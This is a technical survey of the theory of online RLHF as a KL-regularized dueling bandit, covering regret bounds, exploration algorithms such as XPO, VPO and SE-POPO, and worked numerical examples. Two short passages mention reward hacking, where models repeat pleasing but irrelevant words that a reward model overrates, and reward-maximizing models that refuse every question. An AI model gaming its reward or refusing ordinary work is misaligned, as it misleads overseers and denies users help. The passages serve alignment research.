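# KL-Regularized Contextual Dueling Bandits as a Theory of Online RLHF

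## Online RLHF written as a bandit problem

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. It starts with a model already trained to predict text and then to imitate examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning). Annotators mark the better of two answers to the same prompt, and training makes answers like the preferred one more probable. Developers ask for comparisons because people find it easier to rank two answers than to score either one.

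RLHF is online when developers alternate between collecting comparisons and training the model. The model answers a prompt twice, an annotator or another model picks the better answer, the developers update the model on all the comparisons gathered so far, and the updated model answers the next prompts. In practice, the comparisons arrive in large batches. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) reports that the teams that built Claude and Llama 2 repeated this process about once a week, giving each new model to paid crowdworkers.

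Since December 2023, when Xiong and colleagues posed the problem in this form, theorists have studied online RLHF as a KL-regularized contextual dueling bandit. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly picks among options and sees only the outcome of its own picks, so it must sometimes pick options whose value it does not yet know. The problem is contextual if the learner sees some information before each pick, and dueling if the outcome is only which of two options won. KL regularization penalizes moving away from a starting model.

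### From training rounds to duels

The dueling bandit problem is older than language models. In *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem*, Yue, Broder and colleagues use the example of a company that installs a search engine with K built-in ranking functions and wants to find the best one for its documents. A user's click does not give a ranking a score, but if the engine mixes results from two rankings on one page, the clicks show which of the two the user prefers. Each round is then a duel between two options, and the learner sees only the winner.

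Online RLHF fits this framework with few changes. The context is a prompt x, which the theory assumes is drawn independently from a fixed distribution d. An action is a response a. The policy π is the language model, which assigns a probability π(a|x) to each response a given x. A duel is one labelled pair of responses, with outcome y = 1 if the first response wins and y = 0 if the second does.

The bandit formulation simplifies RLHF in several ways. It treats a whole response as a single action, whatever its length, and can represent a conversation of several turns only if the prompt includes the whole history. It also assumes that the next prompt does not depend on the model's last response, and that the probability of annotators preferring one response over another is the same in every round.

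The number of actions is also far larger than in a search engine choosing among K rankings. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word-pieces, there are about 10^470 possible responses of 100 pieces, so a learner will never try most of them and has to generalize from the few it has seen. Theorists handle this by giving the learner a class of candidate reward functions and assuming that the true one is in the class. This assumption is called realizability, and nearly every theorem in the field relies on it.

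### How a comparison depends on reward

The usual link between rewards and comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model, which Yue and colleagues already listed among the examples that their theory covers. It assumes that each response has a true reward R\*(x, a), which nobody observes, and that

P(a¹ beats a² given x) = σ(R\*(x, a¹) − R\*(x, a²)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Given a set of labelled pairs, the learner estimates the reward by maximum likelihood. It picks from its class the function R that maximizes the sum, over all pairs, of

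y · log σ(R(x, a¹) − R(x, a²)) + (1 − y) · log σ(R(x, a²) − R(x, a¹)).

This is ordinary logistic regression on reward differences. Adding a constant to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no preference probability, so comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of reward. The constant does not change the policies that the theory recommends either, as the formula in the next part shows.

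The scale of the rewards, however, does matter. Under Bradley–Terry, a response whose reward is higher by 1 wins 73% of the time. Much of the theory assumes rewards between 0 and 1, which implies that the worst response to a prompt still beats the best one in at least 27% of comparisons. Annotators who compare a correct answer with gibberish are surely more consistent than that. Describing them requires a larger reward range B, the largest difference in reward that the model class allows between two responses.

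A larger reward range makes large differences between responses harder to estimate, because the logistic curve flattens at its ends. Its slope at a difference of B is 1/(2 + e^B + e^(−B)), which is 0.25 at a difference of 0, about 0.20 at 1, and under 0.007 at 5. A response that is five units better wins 99.3% of duels and one that is six units better wins 99.8%, so telling five from six takes a great many duels. Xiong and colleagues carry a constant of exactly this form through their bounds.

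The Bradley–Terry model also rules out cycles, in which annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Some later work drops the reward and allows any table of win probabilities, which is called the general preference model.

### The objective and its exact solution

The learner is not after reward alone. Let π0 be the reference policy, the fixed starting model, which is usually the one that comes out of supervised fine-tuning. The regularized value of a policy π is

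J(π) = E over x from d of [ E over a from π of R\*(x, a) − (1/η) · KL(π‖π0) ].

KL(π‖π0) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, also called the reverse KL in this direction. It is the average of log(π(a|x)/π0(a|x)) over responses drawn from π. It is large when π favors responses that are rare under π0. For a policy that always gives one response, to which π0 assigns probability p, the divergence is log(1/p), or 0.36 for p = 0.70 and 3.00 for p = 0.05. It is infinite if π ever gives a response that π0 could never produce. Dropping responses that π0 does give adds fairly little to the divergence.

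η is the inverse of the penalty weight, so a large η means weak regularization. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (Wang, Hong and Wang, 2026) and most other recent papers use this convention. Xiong and colleagues use η for the penalty weight itself, so the value of 0.1 in their experiments corresponds to η = 10 here.

J has an exact maximizer for any reward function R, and the proof takes a few lines. Fix a prompt and define the Gibbs policy

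π_R(a|x) = π0(a|x) · exp(ηR(x, a)) / Z(x), where Z(x) is the sum of π0(a|x) · exp(ηR(x, a)) over all responses.

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives R = (1/η) · [log(π_R/π0) + log Z]. Now put this expression for R into the value of an arbitrary policy π. The log π0 terms cancel, and what remains is

E_π[R] − (1/η) · KL(π‖π0) = (1/η) · log Z − (1/η) · KL(π‖π_R).

The first term on the right does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when its two policies are the same, so π_R is the unique maximizer and the maximum is (1/η) · log Z. Wang and colleagues state both facts as a lemma, as do Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025) in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*.

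The best policy multiplies the starting model's probability of each response by a factor that grows exponentially with the response's reward. Adding a constant to all the rewards multiplies every factor equally, and this change cancels in Z. Comparisons don't determine the overall level of the rewards, but the best policy doesn't depend on it.

The argument assumes that a policy can set its probabilities freely at every prompt, which a neural network with shared weights cannot quite do. It is also infeasible to compute Z by summing over 10^470 responses. Theorists therefore assume an oracle that returns the exact Gibbs policy for any reward function.

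The formula can also be solved for the reward. If π is the Gibbs policy of some reward, that reward is (1/η) · log(π/π0), up to a constant for each prompt. Substituting this into the Bradley–Terry likelihood gives a training loss that contains only π and π0, with no separate reward model. This is direct preference optimization (DPO), which many developers use instead of training a reward model and then running reinforcement learning.

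### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. The reference policy assigns them probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and their true rewards are 0, 0.5 and 1, so the more likely a response is, the lower its reward. For η = 2, the weights π0 · exp(ηR) are 0.70, 0.68 and 0.37, which sum to 1.75. Dividing each weight by this sum gives the Gibbs policy, and half the logarithm of the sum is that policy's J.

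| Policy | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Expected reward | KL from π0 | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference π0 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.175 | 0 | 0.175 at any η |
| Best policy at η = 2 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Best policy at η = 10 | 0.0006 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 2.79 | 0.70 |
| Always response 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3.00 | −0.50 at η = 2, 0.70 at η = 10 |

With the strong penalty, the best policy still gives the worst response 40% of the time. This happens even when the true rewards are known, so it is not a failure of learning. With the weak penalty, the best policy is almost indistinguishable from always giving the third response, with values of 0.704 and 0.700 respectively. Much of what the theory proves depends on which of these two regimes η is in.

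When rewards lie between 0 and 1, exp(ηR) and Z both lie between 1 and e^η, so a Gibbs policy raises or lowers the probability of a response under π0 by at most a factor of e^η. This property is central to the analysis in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025). At η = 2 the limit is 7.4, and the third response in the example becomes 4.2 times as probable. At η = 10 the limit is about 22,000, which constrains the policy very little.

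### Why penalize distance at all

Without the KL penalty, the expected reward is linear in the policy's probabilities, so some policy that always gives a single highest-reward response attains the maximum. Earlier theory of learning from preferences used this unpenalized objective. Xiong and colleagues introduced the KL-regularized version because they thought the earlier objective was wrong for a generative model. They objected partly on grounds of variety and fidelity, noting that a model that maximizes a safety reward tends to refuse every question.

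The rest of the complaint is about errors in the estimated reward that the learner maximizes. The estimate is fitted to comparisons of responses that came mostly from π0 or a policy close to it. It is decent on such responses but can be badly wrong on others. The learner picks whichever response has the highest estimate, even if that estimate is mistaken, which is called reward hacking. Xiong and colleagues describe models that repeat pleasing but irrelevant words because the reward model scores them highly.

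A strong penalty limits the harm from a bad reward estimate, but training on that estimate can still be a mistake. Suppose the third of the three responses has a true reward of 0, and its learned reward of 1 is an error. The reward maximizer then earns a true reward of 0, and the Gibbs policy at η = 10 earns 0.02. At η = 2, where the penalty is stronger, the Gibbs policy earns 0.19, which is more than the 0.125 of the untrained model π0. However, its J, computed with the true rewards, is only 0.07, while keeping π0 gives 0.125.

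The two reasons justify somewhat different roles for the penalty. If variety and fidelity matter in themselves and the reward fails to capture them, the penalty belongs in the definition of success, as in J. If the concern is errors in the estimated reward, the penalty is a safeguard, and one would expect it to relax as comparisons accumulate and the estimate improves. In J it never relaxes. Even with perfectly learned rewards, a policy that moved far from π0 to collect them would score badly, as the policy that always gives response 3 does in the table at η = 2.

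A theorem about J is therefore about reaching a compromise that the developer fixed beforehand by choosing η. The theory gives little guidance on how to choose η. Zhao and colleagues write that nearly all RLHF practice for aligning language models uses this objective, though the three reports they cite for it date from 2022 and 2023.

### Gap, regret and number of comparisons

Let π\* be the Gibbs policy of the true reward. The gap of a policy π is J(π\*) − J(π), and π is ε-optimal if its gap is at most ε. By the identity in the proof above, the gap also equals (1/η) · KL(π‖π\*), averaged over prompts. The gap is therefore small exactly when π is close to π\* in average KL divergence. This is not true when reward is the only goal, because two responses may then be equally good and an optimal policy may choose either.

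Regret is the sum of the gaps over T rounds,

Reg(T) = Σ over t = 1, …, T of [J(π\*) − J(π_t)],

where π_t is the policy in round t. Sample complexity is the number of comparisons that a learner needs before it can output an ε-optimal policy. Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul (2018), in *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits*, a survey of the older field, put the difference neatly. Regret depends on which options the learner compares, while sample complexity counts every comparison the same. Theorems bound both quantities with probability at least 1 − δ, for a small δ that the learner chooses.

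A bound on regret gives a bound on sample complexity. If the gaps over T rounds sum to Reg(T), a policy picked at random from those rounds has an average gap of Reg(T)/T. Reaching an average gap of ε therefore takes about 1/ε² comparisons if regret grows like √T. It takes about 1/ε, up to logarithmic factors, if regret is logarithmic, as later papers prove under the KL penalty. At ε = 0.01, these are 10,000 and 100 comparisons before constants, which can be very large.

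All such bounds should be compared with the gap of a learner that does nothing and keeps π0. In the example, that gap is 0.10 at η = 2 and 0.53 at η = 10. In general, Hoeffding's lemma caps it at ηB²/8, so if η is below 8ε/B², the untrained model is already ε-optimal and the learner needs no comparisons. When a bound looks impressive for a very strong penalty, much of the reason may be that π0 was already close to optimal. At η = 10 and B = 1 the cap is 1.25, which is more than the whole range of rewards, so there the learner has to improve on π0.

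Xiong and colleagues distinguish three settings by where the comparisons come from. In the offline setting, the learner has only a fixed set of labelled pairs, so its success depends on coverage, meaning how well the rewards of a good policy's responses can be estimated from that set. In the online setting, the learner chooses responses and receives new labels for them. The hybrid setting starts with a fixed set and adds new comparisons. Their example is Llama 2, which started with about 1.5 million public comparisons, to which its developers added 1.4 million more along the way.

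In this terminology, a method is online if it collects new human judgements as it learns. The common recipe fits one reward model and then runs reinforcement learning against it. Xiong and colleagues class this as offline because no annotator sees the millions of new responses it generates.

### Charging only the first response

Theorists have to decide which of the two responses in a duel count toward the regret. Yue and colleagues defined a strong regret, which counts how far both options fall short of the best one, and a weak regret, which counts only the shortfall of the better of the two. Counting both makes sense in their setting because a real user sees results from both rankings. Busa-Fekete and colleagues give the average of the two shortfalls as the common definition and note the odd consequence that regret is zero only when the learner compares the best option with itself, which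 yields no information. A classical algorithm therefore explores, settles on a winner, and in effect stops learning.

In round t the learner samples the first response from a policy π_t¹ and the second from a policy π_t². The KL-regularized theory mostly defines regret as the sum of the gaps of π_t¹ alone. This also differs from weak regret, because it counts the first policy's gap even in rounds where the second policy is better. Xiong and colleagues explain that they want one good policy at the end, and that leaving the second policy out of the regret frees them to choose it for the information its duels provide.

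The choice between one-sided and two-sided regret greatly affects what a regret bound means. The algorithm of Wu and colleagues draws the second response from π0 in every round. If the first policy in the three-response example is already optimal at η = 2, one-sided regret stops growing, but two-sided regret, which averages over both responses, grows by about 0.05 per round and reaches about 520 after 10,000 rounds. An algorithm that always draws its second response from π0 cannot have logarithmic two-sided regret unless π0 is itself optimal.

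In an appendix, however, Xiong and colleagues bound both kinds of regret at the same order by limiting how far the second policy may differ from the first in proportion to the information gained.

Counting regret only for the first response seems fair in a training run with paid annotators, where a poor second response uses up one label and nobody relies on it. It fits less well when a company shows two answers to its own users and asks which they prefer, because those users have to read the exploratory answer too.

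The penalty also eases the tension between learning and exploiting in classical dueling bandits. The best policy is now random, so a learner that samples both responses from it can still compare two different responses. In the example, two draws from the best policy differ 64% of the time at η = 2, but only 6% of the time at η = 10, where the penalty is weaker. With a weak penalty, most of the tension remains, and getting informative duels depends on how the learner chooses the second policy.

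## Proofs for algorithms that explore on purpose

A learner could draw both responses from the current model, refit the model to all the labels so far, and repeat. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, call this passive exploration, because only the model's own randomness produces new responses. They prove that this method can fail even with a single prompt and two responses. For every η above about 11.5, there is a reference policy with which online DPO, with constant probability, stays at least 1/8 below the best J for its first ½·exp(η/8) comparisons.

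A learner that starts from π0 can take a long time to find a good response that π0 almost never gives. Suppose the good response has reward 1, the other response has reward 0, and π0 gives the good response with probability exp(−η/8). A policy that always gives it has a penalty of 1/8 and a reward of 1, so the best policy gives it nearly every time. The learner needs about exp(η/8) draws to see it once, which is 12 draws at η = 20 and about 270,000 at η = 100. Values of η this large occur in practice. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) reports that penalty weights of about 0.01 and 0.02 worked best for InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 instruction-following model. These weights correspond to η of 50 to 100 in the units of InstructGPT's reward model.

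### A main policy and an exploring policy

Xiong and colleagues calculate the second policy instead of leaving it to luck. They assume that the reward is linear, R(x, a) = ⟨θ, φ(x, a)⟩. Here φ(x, a) is a known list of d numbers that describes the response, with length at most 1, and θ is an unknown list of d weights with length at most B. Learning the reward then means learning d numbers. The algorithm runs for T iterations, each with a batch of m prompts:

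1. Fit the weights to all labels so far by maximum likelihood. Call the result θ̂ and the fitted reward R̂.
2. Compute the main policy π¹, which is the Gibbs policy of R̂. It only exploits what the labels have shown.
3. Compute the exploring policy π². Among the policies in a restricted set, it is the one whose responses differ from those of π¹ in the most uncertain way.
4. For each prompt, draw one response from π¹ and one from π², and have the pair labelled.

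For each past duel, let z = φ(x, a¹) − φ(x, a²) be the difference between the two descriptions. The learner keeps the matrix Σ = λI + ∑ zzᵀ, where λ is a small positive constant and the sum runs over past duels. The batch version divides the sum by m. The uncertainty of a new duel with difference z is √(zᵀΣ⁻¹z), written ‖z‖ with the subscript Σ⁻¹.

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality justifies this formula. It shows that two candidate weight vectors can disagree about the reward difference in a new duel by at most the duel's uncertainty times the root sum of squares of their disagreements over all past duels. Candidates that agree on the old data must therefore nearly agree wherever uncertainty is small. Suppose d = 2 and λ = 1, and the learner has run 100 duels in which the two responses differed by one unit in the first feature only, and one duel in which they differed by one unit in the second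 feature only. Another duel of the first kind has uncertainty 0.10, and another of the second kind has uncertainty 0.71.

The number of duels whose uncertainty exceeds any fixed level is also limited, no matter how the learner picks its duels. Xiong and colleagues use a known lemma that gives this limit. For d = 100 and λ = 1, the uncertainty can exceed 0.5 in at most about 2,300 duels, however long the run lasts. The eluder dimension extends this kind of count to nonlinear rewards.

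The restricted set keeps the exploring policy from wandering off. Let φ(x, π) be the average description of the responses that π gives to x, and let w be a width such that θ̂ lies within w of the true weights θ\*, measured in the norm of Σ, with high probability. A policy π belongs to the set if

(1/η) · KL(π‖π¹) ≤ w · ‖φ(x, π) − φ(x, π¹)‖ with subscript Σ⁻¹, summed over the prompts of the batch.

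The left side is the distance from the main policy, and the right side is the information the duels would provide. π¹ always qualifies because both sides are then zero.

The set contains the best policy π\*, although the learner does not know π\*. To see why, fix a prompt. Under the fitted reward, π¹ is optimal, so by the identity for Gibbs policies π\* falls short of it by exactly (1/η) · KL(π\*‖π¹). Switching from the fitted reward to the true one changes only the reward terms, which gives

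J(π\*) − J(π¹) = ⟨θ\* − θ̂, φ(x, π\*) − φ(x, π¹)⟩ − (1/η) · KL(π\*‖π¹).

The left side is at least zero because π\* is optimal for the true reward, so the KL term is at most the inner product. By Cauchy–Schwarz, the inner product is at most w times the uncertainty between π\* and π¹, so π\* meets the condition for membership. If the main policy is far from the best one, the fitted reward must be wrong about duels between them, and it can be that wrong only where there is little data.

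The same equation bounds the gap of the main policy by w times the uncertainty between π\* and π¹. The learner cannot compute this quantity, but π² has the largest uncertainty in a set that includes π\*, so the uncertainty between π² and π¹ is at least as large. The learner then runs duels between π² and π¹, so the next batch is informative whenever the main policy might be bad. Only a limited number of batches can be informative, so with enough batches, at least one main policy must be good.

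The theorem shows that with batches of m = d/(γ²ε²) prompts and about d·log d iterations, at least one of the main policies has a gap of order ε with high probability. Here γ is the slope of the logistic curve at a reward difference of B. The total number of comparisons is of order d²/(γ²ε²), up to logarithmic factors. One factor of d comes from estimating d weights to a given accuracy, and the other comes from the number of iterations needed to exhaust the uncertain directions. The bound does not depend on η, and it requires no assumptions about π0 or any earlier dataset.

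For d = 100, B = 1 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 26 million comparisons, ignoring constants and logarithms. That is about nine times what the Llama 2 team had in total. The theorem shows how the number of labels needed scales, but it is not suitable for estimating how many to collect. It also guarantees only that at least one iteration produces a good policy, so the learner needs a validation set to find it. Xiong and colleagues prove a separate result for the case where an existing dataset covers the good responses, using an algorithm that drops the search and draws the second response from π0.

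### Optimism inside the training loss

The uncertainty has no closed formula for a neural network, so Xiong and colleagues use heuristics when they train real models. Two methods from May 2024 avoid computing the uncertainty. XPO, from Xie and colleagues, and VPO, which Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024) propose in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, both add a term to the training loss that makes the fitted reward optimistic.

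VPO starts from J\*(R), the best regularized value that any policy could reach if R were the true reward. The learner picks the R that maximizes

log-likelihood of the labels + α · J\*(R),

where α > 0 sets the strength of the optimism. Among reward functions that explain the labels about equally well, this selects one that promises a lot.

As it stands, the rule is useless. Adding a constant to every reward leaves the likelihood alone and raises J\*, so the maximum is infinite. Cen and colleagues remove this freedom by fixing a calibration policy π_cal and requiring that its average reward be zero. This also makes J\* easy to compute. By the Gibbs formula, R = (1/η) · [log(π_R/π0) + log Z], and J\*(R) is the average of (1/η) · log Z over prompts. Averaging the formula over responses from π_cal makes its left side zero, which leaves

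J\*(R) = −(1/η) · E over a from π_cal of [log π_R(a|x) − log π0(a|x)].

The maximization over policies is gone. The training loss is the DPO loss plus (α/η) times the average log-probability that the trained policy assigns to responses sampled from π_cal. Minimizing it lowers the probability of the responses π_cal tends to give, except where the preference labels keep that probability high.

XPO draws the first response of each duel from the current policy and the second from π0. It adds to the DPO loss α times the sum of log π over the second responses. Xie and colleagues describe XPO as a one-line change to DPO. It amounts to VPO with π_cal = π0, so the J\*(R) in the bonus is the improvement over the reference policy that is possible if R is the true reward.

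The three-response example from the previous section shows what this does at η = 2. With the true rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1, the promised improvement over π0 is 0.10. If the third response had a reward of 2, it would be 0.48. Because π0 gives the third response only 5% of the time, the learner has few labels on it at first. During that time, the likelihood hardly distinguishes a reward of 1 from 2, and the bonus tips the fit toward 2. The Gibbs policy then gives the third response 66% of the time instead of 21%, so the next duels include it often and their labels bring the estimate back down.

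Cen and colleagues prove their regret bound for linear rewards. The guarantee of Xie and colleagues covers general function classes, treats each token as a separate action, and holds whether or not π0 covers the good responses. Li and Yan summarize the regret bounds of this family as √T multiplied by constants that are exponential in quantities such as ηB. Xie and colleagues say their guarantee avoids the exponential dependence on η in the VPO bound. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* that both bounds still depend exponentially on the reward range B.

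### Where the factor e^B comes from

Preference labels give evidence about win rates, so the proofs first bound the error in predicted win rates and then convert it into an error in rewards. The conversion divides by the slope of the logistic curve, which is close to zero when the reward difference is large. At a win rate p the slope is p(1 − p), so the conversion factor is roughly one over the probability that the lower-reward response wins.

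| Win rate of the better response | Reward difference | 1/slope | 1/slope² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 1.0 | 5 | 26 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 11 | 123 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 101 | 10,200 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 1,001 | about 1 million |

Theorems for rewards between 0 and 1 belong in the top row, where no win rate exceeds 73% and the factor is too small to matter. Chen and colleagues point out that such theorems do not cover questions with a single correct answer. If annotators pick the correct answer 99% of the time, B must be at least 4.6, and the factor is near 100.

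The bound of Xiong and colleagues contains 1/γ² (the last column), so the 26 million comparisons computed above become 10 billion at B = 4.6. Part of this increase is an artifact of the proof. For a single pair of responses, estimating the reward difference from n labels gives a standard error of about 1/√(n·p(1 − p)). Reaching an error of 0.1 at a 99% win rate therefore takes about 10,000 labels, whereas the squared factor would imply a million. The remaining factor of 1/γ, about 100, is inherent to duels this lopsided.

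However, a learner can avoid lopsided duels because it chooses both responses, and the slope that matters is the one at the difference in reward between them. Chen and colleagues argue that a weak opponent such as π0 is a poor choice because the current policy wins nearly every duel, even with a mediocre response.

Li and Yan turn this argument into a theorem. Their example has three responses with rewards 0, B and B − 2. The reference policy almost always gives the worst one and gives the other two with probability 1/κ each. If the second response of every duel comes from π0, as in XPO, the learner sees both good responses beat the bad one again and again, and it rates them equally. Direct duels between the two good responses would quickly show which is better, since the better one wins 88% of the time, but they almost never happen. With probability at least 1/64, the gap stays above 0.01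 for the first min(κ, e^B/2) rounds. Because these numbers are small, we learn little from the result about the typical loss, but it does show that no better proof can remove the exponential for this sampling rule.

Drawing both responses from the current policy, as VPO does, can fail too. Li and Yan take three responses with rewards 1, 0 and 0, a uniform reference policy, and a calibration policy π_cal that puts more than half its weight on the best response. With probability 4/9, the first duel leaves out the best response. The labels then carry no information about it, and the bonus favors reward functions that give π_cal a low value, so the fit assigns the best response the lowest possible reward. The next policy chooses that response with probability below e^(−ηB), and the learner keeps comparing the two bad responses. With probability at least 0.16, the gap stays above 1/2 for ½·exp(ηB)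 rounds, which is about 11,000 rounds at ηB = 10. The example depends on an unfavorable calibration policy and does not apply when π_cal is the uniform reference.

### Climbing through better opponents

Chen and colleagues remove the exponential with SE-POPO, an algorithm that replaces the opponent from time to time. Its inner loop runs for T rounds against a fixed opponent policy, drawing the first response from the current policy and the second from the opponent. The bonus in the loss is the current policy's predicted win rate against that opponent, whereas VPO and XPO use a predicted reward.

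They measure the inner loop by its preference regret. In each round, this counts how far the policy's win rate against the opponent falls short of the win rate of the highest-reward policy. They bound it by

√(d·T·log(|𝓡|/δ)) + (T/η)·C, up to constants and logarithms,

where |𝓡| is the number of candidate reward functions and C is the KL divergence of the highest-reward policy from π0. Nothing in this bound grows with e^B, because labels measure win rates directly and the proof never converts them into rewards.

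A developer still wants high reward, so the proof has to convert a shortfall in win rate into a shortfall in reward. Chen and colleagues show that if a response's reward is at most 1 above the opponent's, its shortfall in reward is at most 20B times its shortfall in win rate. This bound fails against a bad opponent, but the inner loop still makes progress. Suppose the opponent's responses are 10 units of reward below the best. The best response wins practically every duel, and a policy that comes within five percentage points of that win rate wins 95% of them, so its reward is about 3 units above the opponent's. That policy becomes the next opponent, and after about B such replacements the opponent is good enough for the bound to hold.

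The total is of order d·B⁷·log(|𝓡|/δ)/ε² comparisons. Chen and colleagues present this as the first polynomial dependence on B, which answers a question Xie and colleagues had left open. For moderate B, however, the bound is no improvement. Ignoring constants, B⁷ is larger than the 1/γ² of Xiong and colleagues until B reaches about 6.6, where the better response wins 99.9% of the time. Compared with a bound containing a single factor e^B, B⁷ would be smaller only beyond B = 21.

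The theorem also differs from the earlier ones in its aim, which is high reward without the KL penalty. It requires the penalty weight 1/η to shrink faster than 1/√T. It also assumes that win rates themselves are linear in known features, which is not true of Bradley–Terry with linear rewards, although an appendix extends the result to a broader class. C must be moderate, so the result still depends on the reference policy, but only through the logarithm of the probability that policy gives to the highest-reward response.

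### A slower rate in place of an exponential

Li and Yan keep η fixed and judge the learner by J. Their algorithm resembles VPO, except that the calibration policy is the current policy, which changes every round. Each duel compares a response from the current policy with one from the previous round's policy. The regret already counts each of these policies in its own round, so the regret bound also limits the regret from showing users both responses.

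They prove regret of order T^((β+1)/(β+2)), times κ^β and a polynomial in B, log T and the number of responses. Here β is the penalty weight 1/η, and κ limits how strongly π0 may favor a response that people clearly dislike over one they prefer. The sample complexity is about ε^(−(2+1/η)) comparisons. At ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, this is 16,000 for η = 10, 100,000 for η = 2 and 100 million for η = 0.5. As η goes to infinity, the regret rate approaches the usual √T.

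A stronger penalty (smaller η) makes the bound worse, even though it holds the policy closer to where it started. This is because the proof adds up, over all rounds, the error in the estimated reward difference between the two responses compared. Under a Gibbs policy, the odds of giving the worse of two responses are their odds under π0 times exp(−η · difference). For a difference of 2, that factor is 2 in a billion at η = 10, so the worse response soon disappears from the duels and its error stops adding to the sum. At η = 0.5 the factor is 0.37, so the learner never stops giving the worse response, as the objective requires. The resulting lopsided duels teach it little, so the error shrinks slowly and keeps adding to the sum. A stronger penalty also raises the power of κ. With κ = 1 million, κ^(1/η) is 4 at η = 10 and 1 million at η = 1.

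Li and Yan conjecture that this is unavoidable with polynomial constants, and that any method without an exponential must have a slower rate that depends on the penalty. They expect a stronger penalty to slow learning because it puts more weight on staying close to the reference. SE-POPO does not refute the conjecture, because its penalty vanishes, and without a penalty their own bound is also of order √T. The logarithmic rates in the next section do not refute it by themselves either, since their constants would also have to be free of exponentials.

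When the penalty is very strong, the slow rate is very unlikely to reflect the problem's real difficulty. At η = 0.1 and B = 1, a learner that keeps π0 forever loses at most 0.0125 per round. The slow rate at this η is T^(11/12), and even with a constant of 1, it would take about 10²³ rounds for the bound to fall below the most that learner could lose in total.

The setting is also narrow. It has no prompts, and the bound contains a factor of at least the square of the number of responses. That factor is at least a million for a thousand responses, and a language model has vastly more possible responses.

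### Bonuses that depend on the data collected

*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents DEPO, the newest of these methods, which returns to the elliptical term. The bonus is again a predicted win rate against an opponent policy. Before computing the win rate, the learner raises the predicted reward difference between a pair of responses by a width times the pair's elliptical uncertainty, so pairs unlike those already compared get a larger increase. The features come from the internal activations of a frozen copy of the model, compressed to 512 numbers. Zhang and colleagues argue that earlier bonuses depend on averages over the current policy, which a learner estimates poorly from limited comparisons. A learner that misjudges a kind of response early may then stop sampling it for many rounds.

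In general, Zhang and colleagues bound the preference regret by √T·log(|𝓡|/δ) + e^(O(S))·d·√T, up to logarithms, where S bounds the length of the true weights θ\* and so acts as the reward range. The exponential returns because DEPO's proof needs a confidence interval for reward differences, which again requires dividing by the slope. SE-POPO's analysis avoids this by using the labels to bound the win rates directly. Zhang and colleagues call their improvement orthogonal to the work on reward scale.

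The improvement is a second bound for diverse data, meaning that in every round the expected value of zzᵀ is at least μ in every direction of feature space. The term d·√T then becomes √(d·T/μ), plus a part that does not grow with T. Under Zhang and colleagues' own assumptions, the part that grows with T cannot be tighter than the worst case, although they present the bound as potentially tighter. They require every z to have length at most 1, so the expected squares of its components along d perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, and μ is at most 1/d. The new term equals d·√T when μ = 1/d and is larger for any smaller μ.

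The theorem therefore leaves open whether the data-dependent bonus saves comparisons. The evidence for the bonus comes from experiments, which a later section covers. In those experiments, Zhang and colleagues set the width to a small constant divided by the median uncertainty of past duels, instead of using the width from the proof, which grows like e^S.

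## Proofs of logarithmic regret under the KL penalty

The regret bounds in the previous section all grow at least as fast as √T, and the sample complexities at least as fast as 1/ε², which are the same rates a learner faces without a KL penalty. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) showed that the penalty allows a lower sample complexity, of order η/ε, once ε is small. Its proof uses the fact that when the learned reward is slightly wrong, the gap of the resulting Gibbs policy is proportional to the square of the error. Earlier proofs had bounded the gap by the error itself.

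### What the older proofs lose

Let R̂ be the learned reward and π̂ its Gibbs policy. Xiong and colleagues' equation for the gap of the main policy holds for any reward class in the form

J(π\*) − J(π̂) = E_π\*[R\* − R̂] − E_π̂[R\* − R̂] − (1/η) · KL(π\*‖π̂).

The older proofs drop the KL term, which only makes the right side larger. They then bound each of the two averages by the typical size of the error R\* − R̂. This size is of order 1/√n after n samples, so reaching a gap of ε takes about 1/ε² samples.

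The proof loses the logarithmic rate when it treats the two averages separately, in the step after it drops the KL term. Both are averages of the same error, taken under two policies that become more alike as the error shrinks, so the difference between the averages is a product of two small quantities. Zhao and colleagues, in their 2025 paper, trace the loss of the rate to the dropped KL term, but dropping it loosens the bound by only a factor of about two when the errors are small.

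In the three-response example from the first section, suppose η = 2 and the learner underestimates the third reward by 0.2 but gets the other two right. The best policy gives the third response 21.1% of the time, and the learned policy 15.2%. The difference between the average reward errors under the two policies is 0.2 × (0.211 − 0.152) = 0.012, and subtracting the KL term leaves the true gap of 0.0057. The older proofs add the two averages and get 0.2 × (0.211 + 0.152) = 0.073.

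| Error in the third reward | True gap | Older bound (sum of the two averages) | η · mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.0057 | 0.073 | 0.017 |
| 0.1 | 0.0015 | 0.039 | 0.0042 |
| 0.01 | 0.000017 | 0.0042 | 0.000042 |

Halving the error from 0.2 to 0.1 cuts the true gap to about a quarter but only halves the older bound. At an error of 0.01, the older bound is about 250 times the true gap. The last column shows the bound that Zhao and colleagues proved in 2024, which stays within a factor of three of the true gap.

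### The gap as a variance

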